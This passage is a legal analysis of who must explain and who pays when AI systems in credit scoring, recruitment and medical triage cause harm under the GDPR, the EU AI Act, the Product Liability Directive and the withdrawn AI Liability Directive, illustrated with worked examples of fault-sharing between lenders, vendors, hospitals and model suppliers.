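In the United States, the lender has a duty to explain the decision however it uses the score, but under Article 22 of the GDPR, who has that duty depends on how the lender uses the score.

| How the lender uses the score | Who must explain in the United States | Who must explain under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses everyone below a cut-off | The lender | The score company, and the lender for its own automated decision |
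| A person weighs the score with other evidence | The lender | Possibly nobody |

The American rule gives a lender a reason to demand explanations before signing a contract. The European rule gives a score company a reason to prepare them, but also a reason to tell customers not to rely too heavily on the score. PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to stay outside Article 22 to show that the score played only a supporting role in an overall assessment. The applicant benefits from human judgment if that assessment is real, but if an employee merely confirms the score and files a note about income, the applicant gets neither an independent decision nor an explanation.

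Other EU law partly closes this gap. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involved automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. Lenders will often need the score company's help to answer, so European lenders have much the same incentive as American ones. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation from deployers.

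When a lender follows a credit score without thinking, *SCHUFA* brings the company that produced it within Article 22, whereas a jury dividing fault might instead increase the lender's share of the blame. These rules can coexist because the duty to explain, unlike the final cost of a loss, can fall in full on both companies.

### An explanation is not compensation

Suppose an American lender refuses an applicant because a vendor's model underestimates her creditworthiness, and she pays $6,000 more in interest elsewhere. If the refusal letter accurately states the factor that lowered her score, the lender has met its duty to explain, and she can't recover the $6,000 merely because the model was wrong. If the letter gives a false reason, she can sue for any harm that caused, such as the cost of trying to fix the wrong problem, and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. She would still need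 a separate claim, such as discrimination, to recover for the refusal itself. The notice rule doesn't divide the $6,000 between the lender and the vendor.

European applicants can seek compensation for breaches of the GDPR. In LG Bayreuth (2025), the court awarded 3,000 euros for several breaches and recognised that opaque processing can cause compensable harm by leaving a person feeling powerless. PayTechLaw reports that a court in Bamberg awarded 1,000 euros and that SCHUFA planned to appeal both judgments. Up to that point, people had sued only SCHUFA, not the lenders that used its scores.

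Where a lender and a score company are both responsible for damage from the same processing, Article 82 of the GDPR makes them jointly and severally liable to the applicant, and a company that pays in full can recover the other's share. A company escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, and a clear letter sent after the refusal doesn't prove that.

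## The EU AI Act: duties along the supply chain

The rules on credit scores mostly apply after a company has refused somebody. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also sets duties that companies must meet before they sell or use a system. Its strictest rules cover systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives software that sorts CVs as an example. The Act calls a developer a "provider", but a company can become a provider without developing anything.

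Suppose an employer in Milan buys a recruitment tool from a vendor in Berlin, which built it on another company's language model. The tool extracts the main facts from each CV, compares them with the job description, scores every applicant and puts the 20 highest scorers on a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. Like the Denver tool, it gives lower scores to people who graduated long ago, so a well-qualified 58-year-old misses the shortlist.

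Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined a tool of this design with staff from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They broke the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for the vendor. Many of the vendor's answers depend on what the model company is willing to tell it.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover recruitment tools from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, the rules will now apply from 2 August 2028. The dates were moved mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies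 had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management.

A vendor that lawfully sells even one copy of a tool before 2 December 2027 can go on selling the same tool outside the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early. But a tool built on a language model may not stay exempt for long, because model companies retire old models, and switching to a new one could well count as a significant change.

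### From the model company to the vendor

Article 53 requires the supplier of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that other companies can build into systems for many tasks, to prepare two sets of documents. The first goes to companies that build on the model, and must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The second goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Annexes XII and XI, respectively, list the minimum contents of each set.

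| Subject | What the vendor gets | What authorities can also get |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, the kinds of system the model suits | |
| Design | Architecture, number of parameters, formats of inputs and outputs | Main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the training optimised for |
| Training data | Type, origin and curation | Amount, main characteristics, and methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias |
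| Testing | Nothing specific | How the company tested the model, and the results |

The last row matters most to the vendor. Annex XII does not list error rates, bias test results or any method for explaining an output. The vendor could argue that Article 53 entitles it to such results because it needs them to comply with the Act, but the same article protects the model company's trade secrets.

The voluntary code of practice for model companies does little to change this. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) provides a standard documentation form. Authorities can request parts of the form that the vendor never sees, including when they check a high-risk system that one company built on another's model. The regulator may therefore know more about the model than the vendor does, as with the FDA's confidential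 files.

A company that releases its model under a free and open-source licence generally does not have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The vendor can examine an open model directly, and Punzi and colleagues note that this allows kinds of evidence that a closed model may not, such as an analysis of which features mattered.

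These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model companies that break them. The high-risk rules do not apply yet.

### From the vendor to the employer

The vendor has most of the duties because it is the provider of the high-risk system. Under Article 13, it must make the tool transparent enough for the employer to interpret the scores and use them appropriately. It must also supply instructions that cover:

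- the tool's intended purpose;
- its accuracy, including the measures used in testing and, where appropriate, results for particular groups of people;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm;
- where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps to explain an output;
- how people should oversee it, and how the employer can collect and read its logs.

Most of these duties concern documentation. The Act mentions explanations of single outputs only with the qualifier "where applicable", so a tool that shows only a score might comply if the vendor explained clearly enough in the instructions for recruiters what the score meant. The Act also does not require the vendor to test whether an explanation is faithful.

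Article 14, on human oversight, requires the vendor to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a score, and stop the tool. These requirements cover all three conditions for blaming a deployer except faithfulness.

The vendor of a recruitment tool carries out its own conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the Act's requirements, and no outside body has to approve the tool before sale. A national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, can inspect the tool later. If the same company had made both the model and the tool, the AI Office would supervise it instead.

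A vendor that doesn't look for faults is less protected under the EU AI Act than under the RISE Act or Colorado's law. The Act requires vendors to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a hiring tool that marks down older applicants is an obvious one. But under the Act's data rules, a vendor that does no training of its own has to check only its test data for bias, and the company that trained the model has no general duty to find out how it treats older applicants. The vendor's tests may therefore be the only ones that could reveal the problem.

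### From the employer to the applicant

Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions, monitor the tool, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Digital Omnibus weakened the Act's general duty to train staff about AI, but did not change this requirement. The employer must ensure that input data is relevant and representative only if it controls that data, and must keep logs for at least six months only if it controls them.

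An explanation could trigger a further duty for the employer. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay and to suspend use of the tool. Suppose the recruiter's screen shows the line "graduated over 30 years ago: lowers score". The employer, which might otherwise have had no reason for suspicion, now has good reason to suspect age discrimination and could break Article 26 by carrying on.

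The vendor still has to correct, withdraw or disable the tool. The explanation adds to the employer's duties without reducing the vendor's, so the Act contains only the half of the proposal that Selbst's argument supports.

Article 86 lets the applicant ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. She has this right even if a recruiter made the final decision, as long as the employer based that decision on the tool's output and it significantly affected her. Article 86 therefore applies in many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. It formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so she probably can't rely on it for a recruitment tool before December 2027.

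An honest answer might be that her score kept her off the shortlist and that her graduation date lowered it. The employer can give that answer only if the tool provides this information. Like an American lender with an opaque model, the employer is not exempt if it doesn't know the answer. But no article expressly requires the vendor to supply the information for an Article 86 answer. According to Punzi and colleagues, if the model company withholds information, the vendor has less evidence that its tool complies, the employer finds it harder to oversee the tool, and the applicant bears the consequences. A careful employer would use the purchase contract to require the vendor to supply the information needed to answer applicants.

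### When the employer becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company in three situations, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text. A deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
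2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose the provider assessed.

| What the employer does | Who has the provider's duties for this system |
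|---|---|
| Receives a faithful explanation of every score | Vendor |
| Ignores a warning on the screen | Vendor, although the employer may break Article 26 |
| Puts its own name on the tool | Employer |
| Retrains the tool on its past hires, which the vendor had not planned for, and makes it less accurate | Employer |
| Ranks applicants with a general chatbot that was not meant for hiring | Employer |

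None of the triggers depends on what the employer understands. An employer remains a deployer even if it has a perfect explanation of every score, and it becomes the provider if it puts its logo on a tool it can't interpret. This makes sense for modifications and new purposes, because a company that retrains a tool, or decides to use a chatbot for hiring, creates a risk that the original provider may never have assessed. The company can also remove that risk by reversing its decision. The reasoning fits rebranding less well, because putting a logo on a tool doesn't give the employer the power to fix the model.

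Neither the second nor the third trigger clearly covers an employer who uses the unaltered recruitment tool to choose whom to lay off. The third does not apply, because the tool was already high-risk. The second might, since the definition of a substantial modification mentions changes of purpose, but it isn't clear that using a tool differently modifies it.

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model, which means training it further on new data, can become the provider of a new model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, the subject of Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, roughly set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that uses more than that becomes a provider. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Training on a few hundred thousand CVs would use a tiny fraction of that.

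The amount of computing power doesn't settle whether the company becomes the provider of the recruitment tool. An employer that fine-tunes the tool on its own hiring records, using very little computation, could teach it to repeat old prejudices. If the vendor had not planned for this, the employer may well become the provider of the tool even though it is far below the threshold for the model. That seems right, because a little training can do a great deal of harm in hiring.

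### The help that the first provider owes

Once the employer becomes the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". The vendor keeps its provider duties for the copies it sells to others, and it must help the employer comply. The original Act described this help in general terms. The Digital Omnibus added that it includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

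There is an exception for a provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception helps a chatbot company but not the Berlin vendor, whose tool is already high-risk. If the chatbot's terms forbid ranking job applicants and the employer does it anyway, the employer takes on all of a provider's duties but has no right to the documents it needs to meet them. In practice the employer would have to stop using the chatbot to rank applicants, which is probably the best outcome.

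The newsletter datalawgy reports in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that, under the draft, a provider cannot rely on terms of use that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing or examples promote them. The chatbot would then be a high-risk system from the start, and its maker would be the provider. Colorado's law treats advertised uses in much the same way.

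### The agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) also requires the vendor in Berlin and the model company to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of what suppliers provide, which makes clear that model companies have this duty. It also made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by the same fines as breaches of a provider's main duties. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from Article 25(4), unless the component is a general-purpose model.

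The Act does not define how much information is "necessary" or settle who is at fault if the two companies cannot agree. The Commission appeared not to have issued guidance on this by early December 2026. The amended Act requires it to write guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 but sets no deadline. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification were still in preparation. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary contract terms for vendors and their suppliers, but these do not seem to exist yet. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a separate working draft for public bodies that buy high-risk systems.

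Critics doubt that vendors will get what they need. Punzi and colleagues point out that model companies have the training data, the technical knowledge, the means to run evaluations and the stronger bargaining position, while the vendor is legally responsible for showing that the finished tool complies. A small vendor can hardly threaten to switch if every leading model company offers the same terms. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents widen these information gaps between model companies, vendors and deployers.

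*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), also written for CERRE, explains why sharing information can be difficult for suppliers. They need to protect trade secrets such as source code and model weights, and may regard performance figures as commercially sensitive. Details of security weaknesses could help attackers. Suppliers also may not know that anyone is using their product in a high-risk system. For example, an AI agent might call a search engine while assessing an applicant, and the search company could not realistically sign an agreement with the maker of every such agent. A supplier with thousands of customers could receive many broad requests, and if the duty to share information looks too burdensome, it may refuse to supply high-risk uses at all, including valuable medical ones.

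Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the vendor concerning the high-risk system. Information from further up the chain would pass from one company to the next. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. Vendors could ask only for what a specific legal duty requires, though they could ask for more about components that strongly affect the system's risks. The most sensitive material could go to a regulator or a trusted third party, although Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) does not itself provide for this. Several companies that would have to answer such requests, including Microsoft, gave support or input to CERRE's project.

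The point about unforeseeable uses is persuasive for the search engine but weak for a model company that advertises to recruitment firms. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold model weights but a poor one for withholding the results of a test for age bias, since a competitor would learn little from them about how to build the model. Article 25(5) of the Act protects trade secrets in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention the supplier agreements in paragraph 4. For trade secrets in those agreements, Schnurr relies on a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction.

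The vendor can also learn a good deal by testing the model itself. Punzi and colleagues suggest, among other evidence, a test that removes one item from a CV and measures how the score changes. The vendor could score 1,000 real CVs, move the graduation dates and any other dates that reveal age forward by 20 years, and score them again. This requires access to the model but none of the model company's secrets. Testing can't give the vendor advance notice that the model will change, or a promise that the old version will stay available. The vendor may also lack the model company's logs, which Schnurr says vendors typically cannot see when they use a model through an online connection. Advance notice, access to the old version and logs are modest things to ask for, and a court investigating a rejection would need them too.

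### Fines without compensation

A company that breaks the main duties in Articles 13, 14, 25 or 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a model company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros. The maximum is the lower of the two figures for small and medium-sized companies and, since the Digital Omnibus, for somewhat larger ones. A vendor with a turnover of 10 million euros could owe at most 300,000 euros.

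None of this money goes to the applicant. The Act is a product safety law, based mainly on the EU's power to regulate the single market. It sets duties for companies before and after a sale, and public authorities enforce them. The applicant can complain to an authority, but to get damages she has to use other laws. These are mostly national, since the EU covers compensation for defective products in a separate directive and the Commission has withdrawn its proposal for one on AI liability. The Act doesn't divide fault into percentages, so an explanation can't change anyone's share under it.

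A breach can still help her in court. In many countries, breaking a safety rule is evidence of carelessness. German law goes further and makes a person liable for culpably breaking a statute meant to protect others, if the breach causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. Lawyers disagree about which articles of the AI Act would qualify. In either case, she would have to show that the breach caused her loss. If the employer gave the oversight job to an untrained recruiter, for example, she would need to show that a trained one would probably have noticed the age penalty.

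Her better claim is probably for age discrimination, because EU law generally does not require her to prove the employer was at fault. She has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that a rejected applicant had no right under the equality directives to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information. An employer that ignored an Article 86 request would be withholding information it had a legal duty to provide, so a court should give its silence more weight.

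The employer could also use the Act. If it has to pay the applicant 10,000 euros and tries to recover some of that from the vendor, instructions that left out a known age penalty would be strong evidence for the employer. The vendor would point to the line about graduation dates on the recruiter's screen and to the employer's duty to suspend the tool. A court could accept both arguments and, if national law allows, divide the 10,000 euros between the employer and the vendor, but the vendor would still have to fix the tool.

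## The EU Product Liability Directive: when opacity counts against the maker

Fines under the EU AI Act do not compensate people injured by AI systems. An injured person will soon be able to seek damages from the maker under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. The directive counts software as a product and makes its developer, which it calls the manufacturer, strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect. The injured person must still prove the defect, but if the technology makes that excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court must presume one, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it.

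The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which would have left products sold that day under neither the old law nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date. A system that a hospital bought in 2025 stays under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies it would probably bring it under the new ones, because the Directive's recitals treat such a product as new.

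EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. By September only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026). Twelve others had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that Hungary finished almost a year early, while Lithuania's act takes effect on the day of the deadline. A directive binds governments, so in a country that is late, an injured person generally can't enforce it against a private company. She has to use the old national law, which courts must read in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. The national versions may also differ, for example on non-material damage such as pain and suffering, as LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) reports.

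### Which products and losses the Directive covers

Suppose the hospital with the pneumonia system is in Zagreb and buys the system in 2027, when Croatia's new law applies. The vendor from the earlier example, a device maker, built the system on a model supplied by another company, and that model had learned the asthma rule from hospital records. The doctor again sends the patient home because of a low score, and the patient's losses come to 100,000 euros.

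The system is a product even if the hospital uses it over the internet. The recitals to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) list AI systems as software and treat software as a product however it is supplied. They exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. In *Krone* (2021), the CJEU had already held that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot company might argue that its answers are information too. That argument is weaker for the pneumonia score, which exists only because the software processed this patient's record.

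Under the Directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not enough for a claim on their own. The 58-year-old applicant in Milan therefore can't use the Directive, and neither could a borrower who paid too much interest because of a bad credit score.

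Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. If the device maker had built on such a model, the device maker would be liable for the model's defects and the patient would have no claim against the model's developers. But supply can be commercial even when it is free, so a company that gives a model away to attract paying customers may not be exempt.

### When software is defective

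A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, not what this hospital expected. It considers the design, the instructions, reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability to keep learning after the sale. A pneumonia system that regularly underrates the danger to people with asthma would very probably fail this test. A better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so the device maker can remove the asthma rule without conceding the case.

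Under the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so an AI developer can't avoid liability by saying that its system learned something unintended. While the product is within its control, the manufacturer also remains liable for defects in its later updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

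A developer has a defence if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The developer's own ignorance is not enough, and opacity should not be either, because testing can reveal a dangerous pattern of scores in a model that nobody can explain. The device maker in Zagreb would be unlikely to succeed with this defence, since Caruana and colleagues described the asthma error years ago.

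### Who counts as a manufacturer

The device maker is liable for the whole system, including the model inside it. The model supplier is also liable if a defect in its model made the system defective. The supplier is not liable if it can show that the defect came from the device maker's design or instructions, for example because the device maker's software converted "severe asthma" into a code that the model read as "no lung disease". If either company is outside the EU, the patient can claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

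The hospital normally falls outside the Directive because it only uses the product. The CJEU took this view of the old rules in *CHU de Besançon* (2011), after a defective heated mattress burned a 13-year-old during surgery. The court held that France could keep its own rule making public hospitals liable without fault, as long as it remained possible to pursue the producer. The patient in Zagreb likewise has to bring any claim against the hospital under national law, which usually means proving that the doctor or hospital was careless.

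A deployer becomes a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, puts its name on one as the maker, or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Retraining the system on the hospital's own patients could be a substantial modification. The hospital could then avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification had not affected. This is easy enough to prove when the modification is a new battery in an old machine, but retraining a neural network can change almost every number in it, so a hospital might struggle to prove that it had not changed the asthma rule.

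If the device maker authorised the retraining, the modification stays within its control and the maker remains liable. As under the AI Act, the result does not depend on how well the hospital understood the system.

### Obtaining the evidence

The patient knows only that she has asthma, that her score was low and that she got worse. Under Article 9, this may be enough to request evidence from the defendant. Once she has presented facts and evidence that make her claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrecy does not automatically block disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees the documents or attends the hearing.

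The device maker might respond by handing over several billion model parameters and a database of raw logs. The court can order it to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to the recitals, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it has. A table comparing scores for patients with and without asthma fits that description. It is less clear whether the device maker would have to run LIME on the patient's record, since that would generate new evidence about the score instead of organising existing evidence.

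The patient may be unable to get some important evidence. The hospital has the record of what was on the doctor's screen, but the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so she must rely on national rules to get it. The same applies to a model supplier she has not sued, which gives her a reason to sue both makers. If the device maker has deleted the version that scored her, it can argue that the evidence is no longer at its disposal. The Directive does not specify whether that counts as a failure to disclose.

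### What the court must presume

Article 10 keeps the ordinary rule that the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But it gives her several ways to establish the defect and the causal link without full proof.

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The device maker withholds its test results for asthma patients |
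| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | A defect | The system lacks logging that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect | The system gives every patient the same score |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | The causal link | Patients with wrongly low scores often get worse at home |
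| Full proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | The logs suggest a fault that nobody can explain |

The last row matters most for opaque AI. Suppose the device maker discloses everything it has. In its logs, 18 of 200 low-scoring patients with asthma got much worse within a week, compared with 4 of 200 low-scoring patients without it. Nobody can say how the model reached these scores, and something else about the asthma patients could explain the difference.

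The patient first has to argue that proving the defect is excessively difficult. Under the recitals, she does not have to prove this difficulty or explain which features of the AI system cause it. Machine learning is one of the recitals' examples of complex technology, and a link that she could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings is an example of a complex causal link. She then has to show that a defect is likely, which the figures for the 400 patients might do. If she succeeds, the court must presume that the system was defective. It can presume the causal link in the same way.

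The Directive gives no figure for "likely", but the recitals contrast the word with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. Judges in different countries may well apply different thresholds. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

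Poor explanations may also trigger the safety-rule presumption. A high-risk system that its users can't interpret may break the AI Act's transparency rules, and the patient could argue that those rules exist partly to prevent injuries like hers. For many medical devices, however, that argument won't be available until August 2028, when the Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to them.

### How the maker can answer

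The device maker may rebut any of these presumptions. A counterfactual test on the stored version might show that asthma did not lower her score, and a comparison with equally ill patients might show that asthma does not explain the gap between the groups. Neither test requires a full account of the model's reasoning, but the device maker needs the stored version, good logs and some idea of what to test.

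A developer that has none of these can be held liable for a safe product once the presumption applies. In an ordinary trial, the injured person usually loses if nobody knows why the product behaved as it did, but under the presumption that uncertainty counts against the manufacturer instead. A faithful explanation can therefore help a developer show that its product was safe. An explanation that the developer chose after the injury deserves much less weight, for the reasons Bordt and colleagues give.

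A faithful explanation of a bad product helps the patient instead. The vendor wanted to use the line "asthma: lowers risk" against the doctor, but it is also the best evidence against the vendor. If the screen showed that line, the patient hardly needs a presumption, because the device maker's own software revealed the defect.

This might tempt a developer that doubts its model to leave out explanations. The presumption reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it, because a defect in an opaque model may still be so hard to detect that the patient never sues, or can't show that a defect is likely.

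### What an explanation to the doctor changes

An explanation on the doctor's screen is part of how the manufacturer presents the product, so a court can consider it when deciding what safety people may expect. A tool that helps doctors catch its errors may be safer than one that doesn't, and the manufacturer could try to prove this with a trial in which doctors caught most of the planted errors. But the recitals state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

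The device maker might argue instead that the doctor misused the system by ignoring its reasons. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A tired doctor who accepts a score without reading the factors is at least as foreseeable. The patient could usefully cite the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which explanations did little to stop a biased model from misleading clinicians.

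Even if the doctor was plainly careless, the patient's claim against the makers stays the same, because under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom she is responsible, can reduce it. For example, the court could reduce the patient's award if she ignored clear instructions to return when her breathing got worse.

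The defect must still be one of the causes of the harm. If the doctor had decided to send her home before opening the system, and the score made no difference, the makers owe nothing. An explanation may help them prove this if the records show when the doctor opened it and what she did next. This use of explanations is much narrower than the one proposed.

### Who pays the 100,000 euros

The device maker and the model supplier are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full 100,000 euros from either. Neither a contract between the companies nor a cap in national law can limit her claim. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. She normally loses the right to sue ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge. An opaque defect could easily stay hidden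 for several of those years.

Once the device maker has paid, Article 14 lets it seek recourse from the model supplier under national law. The hospital is not liable under the Directive, so any recourse against it depends entirely on national rules and the purchase contract. The list of factors might save the makers money in these proceedings.

In this example, national law allows recourse against everyone at fault, and the device maker pays the patient first. If the screen had shown no explanation, the court would have put 40 per cent of the blame on the hospital, 45 per cent on the device maker and 15 per cent on the model supplier. Because the doctor ignored a readable warning, the hospital's share rises to 60 per cent, while the device maker's falls to 30 per cent and the model supplier's to 10 per cent.

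| Situation | Patient receives | Hospital bears | Device maker bears | Model supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation on the screen | €100,000 | €40,000 | €45,000 | €15,000 |
| The doctor ignored the asthma line | €100,000 | €60,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| The same, but the hospital is insolvent | €100,000 | €0 | €75,000 | €25,000 |
| The same, but the hospital is solvent and the device maker has waived recourse against the supplier | €100,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 | €0 |

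The third row assumes that the two makers share the hospital's unpaid part in proportion to their blame. The Directive allows the waiver in the last row if the supplier of a software component was a small or micro-enterprise when it put the component on the market. A small supplier would still be liable to the patient if she sued it directly.

The explanation moves 20,000 euros from the makers to the hospital without costing the patient anything. This is the blame form of the proposal, confined to the dispute between the companies. The makers bear the risk that the hospital is insolvent, whereas in the Colorado example the applicant bore that risk for the employer. Unlike the patient, the device maker chose the hospital as a customer and could insure against the loss, which is a reason to accept a result that may seem harsh when the hospital was careless and then failed.

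The patient might also sue only the hospital. If it compensates her, national law may transfer her rights to the hospital or its insurer, and the Directive then allows them to bring her claim against the makers. Hospitals may therefore care a great deal about disclosure and the presumptions, even though the Directive's liability rules do not cover them.

### Whether a fair trial needs an explanation

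Under these rules, the patient can win without learning why the system gave her a low score. The legal scholar Grozdanovski argues in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* that this falls short of a fair trial. The argument starts from early North American cases about AI, in which experts wanted to know how a system worked and litigants wanted to know why anyone should trust its output. The EU's rules on evidence, in contrast, mainly help a court find out whether the developer followed technical standards.

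A developer can follow every standard and still sell a system that makes a serious error about one patient. Grozdanovski therefore wants litigants to have post-hoc explanations of the harmful output as well as records of compliance. Without such explanations, litigants may be unable to contest the other side's account of what caused the harm or to argue on equal terms. This applies to defendants too, whom Grozdanovski calls the forgotten actors in these trials.

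The argument for a right to an explanation seems strongest for defendants. The patient can win compensation through a presumption, but a device maker that built on a closed model may be unable to rebut it without knowing why the model gave that score. A hospital disputing its share of the blame has a similar difficulty. But a post-hoc explanation can be false, and the developer that writes it may have a stake in the result. Letting an independent expert examine the preserved model would do more for a fair trial than a right to the developer's account.

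### The AI Liability Directive and the dispute over its return

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have helped with fault-based claims that the product rules leave out. It would have applied to claims against deployers as well as developers, by any type of victim and for any type of damage that national law compensates. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault, such as a breach of a safety duty. But if it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that it had, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

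One exception in the draft came close to rewarding a company for explaining its system. For high-risk AI, the court would not have applied the presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. A faithful explanation, together with the means to test it, might have met that condition. This would have made the claimant's case harder to prove, but it would not have given the company a safe harbour.

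The proposal would have done little for the patient in Zagreb. A recital excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision, on the ground that causation is no harder to prove there than in other cases. That is doubtful when the advice is a score nobody can explain. The proposal would have done more for an applicant whom software had automatically kept off a shortlist.

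The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects had not looked good before then. Parliament was also divided. Its internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October, and in December the legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

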